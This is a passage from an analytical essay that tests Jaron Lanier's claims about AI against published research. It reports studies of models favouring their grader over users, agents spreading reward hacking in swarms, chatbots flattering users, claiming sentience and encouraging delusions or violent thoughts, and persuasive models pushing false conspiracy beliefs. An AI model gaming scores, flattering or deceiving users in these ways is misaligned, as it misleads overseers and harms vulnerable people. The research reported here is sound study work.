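The proof doesn't settle that doubt, because a program can prove theorems without pursuing anything beyond the proof. Mathematics is also an unusually safe field for a machine to outpace its user, since a computer could still check every line when Alpöge could no longer keep up. Nobody has such a checker for most of the work people now give to AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks on their own.

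### Whether a model represents ideas

Lanier told UnHerd that GPT programs "don't actually represent ideas" and can only mash things up. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues tested something close to this claim in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They asked Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered "Austin". They found an intermediate step in which the model's internal activity represented Texas, although neither the question nor the answer contained that word. When they replaced that activity with the activity for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

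The researchers also had the model write a rhyming couplet. Before it began the second line, it had activated "rabbit" as a candidate for the last word. When the researchers suppressed that word, the model wrote a line with a different ending.

In any ordinary scientific sense, these are representations. Lanier may have something richer in mind, such as meaning as people experience it, which the experiments don't address. But he also told UnHerd that "we don't know what an idea is", and if that's true, he can't know that the models have no ideas.

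Lindsey and colleagues could satisfactorily explain only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and explaining models in general has turned out to be hard. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Jack Lindsey (December 2026) announced that Anthropic's team was moving away from trying to explain models fully and toward safety work that could produce results within 18 months. Translating a model's internal activity into text has gone better. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, but the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary defence.

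This is awkward for Lanier, who expects AI to be easier to explain and control once people stop mystifying it. Anthropic's researchers do treat the model as a mechanism, but they still don't understand much of it. The signatories' complaint that even the makers don't understand these systems is better supported.

### Human text and scores

Lanier's description of AI as "just made of us" best fits the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict the next word of human writing. The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* shows this with a version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, that has had only that stage. Asked who was president in 1880, it continued the text as if in the middle of a history book and made up a president who resigned under fire. After this stage, developers train a model to follow instructions and use reinforcement learning to strengthen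 whatever behavior earns a high score.

One reader objected in the comments that later training only shifts the odds of each next word, and almost all the information still comes from the original text. That may well be right, but any change in a language model's behaviour, including a dangerous one, is a shift in those odds. Some systems also learn without human text. Starting with only the rules, DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero (2017) learned to play Go better than any person by playing against itself.

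It is hard to find out what a model learns from a score, because a model trying to help and one trying to score well behave alike whenever helping earns the score. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark and colleagues, July 2026) describes a way to tell them apart. The researchers, from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, took versions of OpenAI's model o3 from different stages of one training run that had included no safety training. They taught each version that the grader scoring it favoured one thing and that its users or developers wanted another. Later versions were more likely to do what the grader favoured.

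All the versions came from the same run, so the obvious explanation is the additional reinforcement learning rather than the human text they started from. The experiment doesn't show how much released models, which do get safety training, behave this way. Pursuing good marks is also very different from trying to disempower anyone. Still, the result is a measured example of the gap Bengio described between what developers reward and what they want.

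In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (November 2026), Sumer Vaid studied reward hacking, which means earning a score by cheating, in agents that work in groups. Vaid ran 17 preregistered experiments on about 20,000 agents built from six leading models. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Rejecting the teammate's cheat did little to prevent cheating, and the cheating carried over to new tasks. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

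This result fits Lanier's view better than Højmark's result does. People copy colleagues who get away with things, and the models may have learned the pattern from human writing. But the behaviour is just as unwelcome if it came from people, and a supervisor who catches someone cheating would normally expect that to discourage the rest of the team.

### Who chose the score

Lanier could reply that people did all of this, since they wrote the graders, set the tasks, put the agents in groups and decided what to release. He would be right about responsibility, because no company should get to blame its model, and Gebru and colleagues would agree.

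But people can choose a score without choosing what a system learns from it. The developers of o3 presumably didn't want it to favour its grader over its users. Loss of control, in the signatories' sense, requires only that such gaps between what developers want and what systems learn become large and dangerous in more capable systems. Lanier's reply even helps their case, because if people choose the scores and the deployments, they can also choose to wait, and the pause letter was a request that they do so.

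Whether AI is an agent or a tool is also partly up to its designers. Bengio (2025), in *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, proposes "Scientist AIs" that would try to understand the world without pursuing goals in it and could serve as guardrails for systems that do. With his student Eric Elmoznino, he has recommended making AI more like a tool and less like a conscious agent, at least for now. They fear that believing in AI consciousness could hinder efforts to make capable systems safe, according to Meditations on Digital Minds' *On Bengio and Elmoznino's "Illusions of AI consciousness"*.

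Bengio's proposal is very close to Lanier's advice to demote the computer. But Lanier asks people to regard AI as a tool, while Bengio wants engineers to build it as one. The difference matters because Vaid's agents would still have cheated if people had called them tools.

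## Evidence on delusion, manipulation and shared understanding

Lanier's warning that people could "die through insanity" is vague enough to be read in different ways. *Will AI make us crazy?* (Stover, 2023) took it as a warning about mental health and connected it with the anxiety and depression already blamed on social media. Lanier also meant that people could become "mutually unintelligible", which is as much a political problem as a medical one. Researchers can check at least three parts of the warning: whether chatbots make some users lose touch with reality, whether AI makes mass manipulation more effective, and whether people understand one another less.

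### Chatbots and delusions

Psychiatrists define a delusion as a fixed belief that someone keeps despite contrary evidence. Journalists often use the term "AI psychosis" when a chatbot seems to have encouraged a delusion, but it is not a recognised diagnosis.

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed record of such conversations. It draws on 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 people, many of them members of a support group for users harmed by chatbots. One user believed that the chatbot was sentient and that OpenAI was committing genocide, and died by suicide while messaging the chatbot. Another wrote at length as a prophet and tried to found a church.

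The researchers defined 28 kinds of behaviour, had a language model look for them in every message, and checked a sample of 560 by hand. They found delusional thinking in 15.5% of the users' messages. More than 80% of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy, meaning excessive flattery or agreement, and in 21.2% the chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient. Conversations tended to go on much longer after either side expressed romantic interest or affection. When users disclosed violent thoughts, the chatbot encouraged them in a third of cases.

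This is good evidence for Lanier's view that treating software as a mind can hurt people, and in this case the software encouraged the mistake. But the study had no comparison group, so ordinary conversations might contain nearly as much flattery. The researchers also left out logs without signs of delusion, so we can't tell from the sample how common the problem is. A user who is already infatuated would probably keep talking longer anyway.

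In *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) searched the records of 215,712 patients who had received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee between December 2022 and April 2026. They found 28 patients (0.013%) whose notes described chatbot use that made a psychosis worse. Seventeen of the 28 were in their first psychotic episode, compared with 3 of the 17 psychotic patients who had used AI harmlessly.

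Of the 28 people, 24 had already had outpatient psychiatric treatment and 25 had taken psychiatric medication. The researchers judged that the chatbot had amplified existing symptoms in 18 cases and set off new ones in a previously healthy person in only 3. The total is probably too low, because it depends on clinicians asking about chatbots and recording the answer.

Most of the cases (24) entered the records after OpenAI released GPT-4o, a notably sycophantic model, in May 2024. This fits the idea that flattery causes the harm, but more than half of the study period also came after that release, and chatbots were becoming more popular throughout. Bergson and colleagues say their study design can't establish a cause.

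OpenAI's own estimate is larger. Raicu's *About Chatbot Psychosis* quotes the company's October 2025 figures, in which about 0.07% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week, and 0.01% of messages, show possible signs of an emergency related to psychosis or mania. That would be about 560,000 of some 800 million weekly users, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*, although OpenAI warned that its numbers were rough.

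Bergson and colleagues' 0.013% isn't comparable with OpenAI's 0.07%, although they say it "converges" with that figure. Theirs is a share of psychiatric patients over more than three years, while OpenAI's is a share of ordinary users in a single week. The World Health Organization estimates that roughly one person in 300 has schizophrenia, so 0.07% of users might show such signs even if chatbots had no effect. OpenAI's figure does show that a very large number of people talk to ChatGPT during a crisis, when a bad answer could do a lot of harm.

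Individual cases also leave the cause unclear. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties whose chatbot seemed to confirm his delusions and contradicted medical advice, but the episode was classed as substance-induced. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl who exchanged thousands of messages with a chatbot over three months. It told her that a boy returned her feelings and suggested that she had supernatural powers. She arrived at hospital with delusions of grandeur, but also with a fever, a week of total insomnia and fluctuating confusion, so doctors had to look for a physical illness as well.

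Psychotic patients have worked new technologies into their delusions for over a century, according to *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)*, a June 2026 review. In 1919 a psychiatrist described patients who believed that an "influencing machine" was controlling them. Unlike that imagined machine, a chatbot can reply to patients and agree with them. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, propose that a user's existing vulnerability combines with the chatbot's flattery and its tendency to make things up. This is plausible and fits the Vanderbilt records, but it remains a hypothesis. *The Parallel Consultation*, an August 2026 review, concludes that the evidence cannot establish that chatbots cause psychosis or make it worse.

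The best guess is that chatbots can contribute to psychosis in people who already have it or are prone to it. There is much less evidence that they cause it in healthy people.

Companies can also reduce the harm. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that the company cut unsatisfactory answers by 65 to 80% after working with more than 170 mental health experts. Bergson and colleagues cite simulations in which the later GPT-5.2 Instant challenged delusional ideas more often than GPT-4o did. *DelusionEval* (2026), which presents a newer test for such behaviour, argues that developers need to use long, realistic conversations with vulnerable people, because collections of ordinary chats miss much of what goes wrong.

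### AI lovers and addiction

Lanier wrote about emotional attachment in "Your A.I. Lover Will Change You", which his website lists as a New Yorker essay of 22 March 2025. He argued that if AI lovers become even a little normal, "the way you live will be changed", whether or not you have one. NextDraft's *Can’t AI Me Love* quotes him blaming the technology industry's failures on "amnesia and myopia" more than on bad intentions.

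According to WORLD's *Falling in love with AI?*, a sympathetic opinion column, Lanier's essay is about more than chatbots sold as girlfriends or boyfriends. He also asks what happens when people spend hours a day with a cheerful assistant that books their meetings and remembers everything they need. He writes that anyone who falls in love with one is really involved with the people who sell it: "You'll be hiring tech-bro gigolos." In 2023 he had warned that mystifying AI makes people judge badly. He now sharpened that warning by explaining why people might want to be fooled and who would profit.

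Lanier's historical evidence is weaker. He points to the courtesans and geisha who gave powerful men easy companionship, and says he can find no evidence that their societies became more humane or resilient, but this doesn't show that the companionship did any damage.

Moore and colleagues cite surveys in which 16% of American adults said they had used AI for social companionship, and 52% of American teenagers said they did so regularly. Such surveys don't show whether using AI this way makes people lonelier.

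The experimental evidence is inconclusive. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studied 981 people who used ChatGPT for four weeks. Those who used it most were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. The researchers randomly assigned the type of chatbot and conversation, but participants chose how much to use it, so loneliness could have caused the heavy use rather than the other way round. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas and colleagues, 2025) found that a conversation with an AI companion relieved loneliness about as well as one with a person. Both results could be right, since a chatbot could relieve loneliness in the short term even if using it heavily for weeks makes people lonelier.

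Lanier has since put more emphasis on addiction. In 商傳媒's *傑倫·拉尼爾警告：矽谷AI恐陷成癮危機 重蹈社群媒體舊路* (2026), a Taiwanese news report of 2 November, he warns that AI companies are repeating the mistakes of social media. He uses the phrase "addicted to addiction", objects to treating chatbots as a new species and suggests that the industry explore non-addictive alternatives. The report was compiled from foreign media and doesn't identify the interview, so it is better evidence of his theme than of his exact words. The theme is certainly his, because StarTalk's *Fixing the Internet with Jaron Lanier*, the page for his 2026 podcast appearance, lists lawsuits over social media addiction and the "media-addicted personality" among the topics.

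A non-addictive chatbot is a more practical proposal than most of what Lanier said in 2023. But studies of sycophancy suggest that it goes against what users like.

### Whether AI persuades people better

Lanier feared that AI would make propaganda cheaper to produce and more effective. Cheap propaganda can spread widely without changing many minds, so its volume is a poor measure of its influence.

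In *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media and (Sometimes) Real Media*, Barari, Lucas and Munger (2025) found that faked videos could convince nearly half of a representative American sample of a scandal that never happened. But fake headlines and audio recordings worked about as well.

Conversation seems to be a bigger change than video. For *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had nearly 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with 19 language models. A model trained and instructed to be as persuasive as possible shifted people's agreement by an average of about 16 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a control group. More than a third of the immediate effect remained after a month.

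The researchers found that training a model specifically to persuade could raise its effect by as much as 51%, and that instructions to use plenty of facts and evidence also helped. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than a percentage point. That fits poorly with Lanier's strong concern about personal data, as in his scenario of China using TikTok data on the morning of an invasion. But the researchers also made a small open-weight model about as persuasive as GPT-4o, which removes most of the reassurance he took in 2023 from the cost of large models.

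The most persuasive models were also less accurate, which is close to what Lanier fears. In the setup built for maximum persuasion, nearly a third of the checkable claims were wrong.

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) tested whether chatbots could persuade voters during real elections. In the United States in 2024, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. One arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland in 2025, voters who opposed the chatbot's candidate shifted by about 10 points.

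Those are large effects by the standards of political advertising, but the participants had agreed to take part and read what the chatbot wrote. A campaign would first have to get voters to talk to its chatbot. The more likely danger may be a chatbot that people already use every day, whose owner or instructions bias its answers.

### Conspiracy theories, for and against

The same ability can bring people back towards the facts. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and why. GPT-4 Turbo then responded to their specific reasons over three rounds of conversation. Belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect had not faded two months later. A professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of a sample of the AI's claims as true. *Just the facts* (2025), a follow-up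 by the same researchers, found that the effect came mostly from the evidence the AI presented, because it largely disappeared when they stopped the AI from using evidence.

The result was encouraging, especially because many psychologists had thought that believers in conspiracy theories were hard to persuade with facts. It is also evidence against the idea that talking to a machine inevitably makes people lose touch with reality.

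Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) then tested the reverse in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*. They had 2,724 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with GPT-4o, which argued for or against it. A version without safeguards raised belief about as effectively as it lowered it, and the standard version had similar effects. Participants rated the AI more favourably when it argued for the conspiracy. A second conversation correcting the falsehoods reversed the increase in belief, and telling the model to use only accurate information greatly reduced its ability to mislead.

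The experiments fit Lanier's insistence that people decide what the technology does, since the model could push either way depending on its instructions. But they don't support his stronger expectation that society will drift towards confusion, because that depends on which instructions people most often encounter outside the laboratory.

### Whether people understand one another less

In 2025, Lanier told The Creative Process that young people tend to accept every left-wing idea or every right-wing idea at once, an example of the divisions that worry him. He wished he could get them to agree with two-thirds of a side's ideas and question the rest. But he was talking about social media, and American politics was becoming more hostile long before ChatGPT, so it is hard to tell how much chatbots have contributed to changes in how divided people are since 2022.

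Experiments on sycophancy provide more useful evidence. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports that 11 models approved of users' actions about 50% more often than people did, even when the user described deceiving or manipulating someone. The researchers also ran two experiments with 1,604 people, some of whom discussed a real conflict of their own. After talking to a sycophantic model, people were more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also trusted that model more and were more willing to use it again.

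*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar effect in politics. In three experiments with 3,285 people, short conversations with an agreeable chatbot made people's political views more extreme and increased their certainty, while a chatbot that challenged them had the opposite effect. Participants preferred the agreeable chatbot and considered it unbiased.

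These studies are probably the best support for Lanier's warning about mutual understanding. They involve only a product that people like because it agrees with them, with no mental illness or foreign enemy. They also explain why his non-addictive chatbot may be hard to sell. Still, the researchers measured attitudes and intentions after short conversations, so nobody can tell from the results how years of use would affect a marriage or a parliament.

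A different worry is that AI makes everyone sound alike. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang et al., 2025) found that many language models often gave nearly the same answers to open-ended questions. When asked for a metaphor about time, for instance, many called it a river or a weaver. *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024) found that writers who received ideas from AI wrote stories that readers rated more highly but that were more alike.

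Sameness would be a loss, but a different one from the loss Lanier described. People who get the same metaphors from the same program should find one another duller but easier to understand. It would be worse if everyone repeated the same mistake.

AI can also help people who disagree move closer together. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports tests of a Google DeepMind system with more than 5,000 people in Britain. Small groups wrote down their opinions on questions such as immigration and childcare, and the AI drafted a statement that it predicted the group would endorse. Members criticised the draft, and the AI revised it. Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and group members agreed with one another more afterwards.

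Lanier described almost exactly this in 2023, when he imagined two friends asking a program to combine their opposing essays. The result supports his hope, but the participants had volunteered to deliberate, and agreeing on a statement is easier than living with a decision. A group can also agree on a bland statement without its members understanding each other any better.

Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023) had come closer to measuring understanding in *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*. They paired people who disagreed about gun control and offered some of them AI suggestions for rewording their messages more respectfully. The conversations went better and partners felt better understood, although neither side's policy views changed much. This was a modest success at improving mutual understanding, which Lanier thinks people most need to preserve.

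### From these harms to extinction

None of the studies measures a path from delusion, persuasion or flattery to human extinction. They record diagnoses, loneliness, points on an opinion scale and willingness to apologise, usually within minutes or months of a conversation. To connect those results with extinction, researchers would have to show that similar effects occur in the people who handle nuclear crises or pandemics, and that they lead to decisions nobody could correct in time. A flattered general might well show poorer judgment in a crisis than one whose advisers argue back, but an experiment in which people argue about gun control can't show how much poorer, or whether anyone would stop the general.
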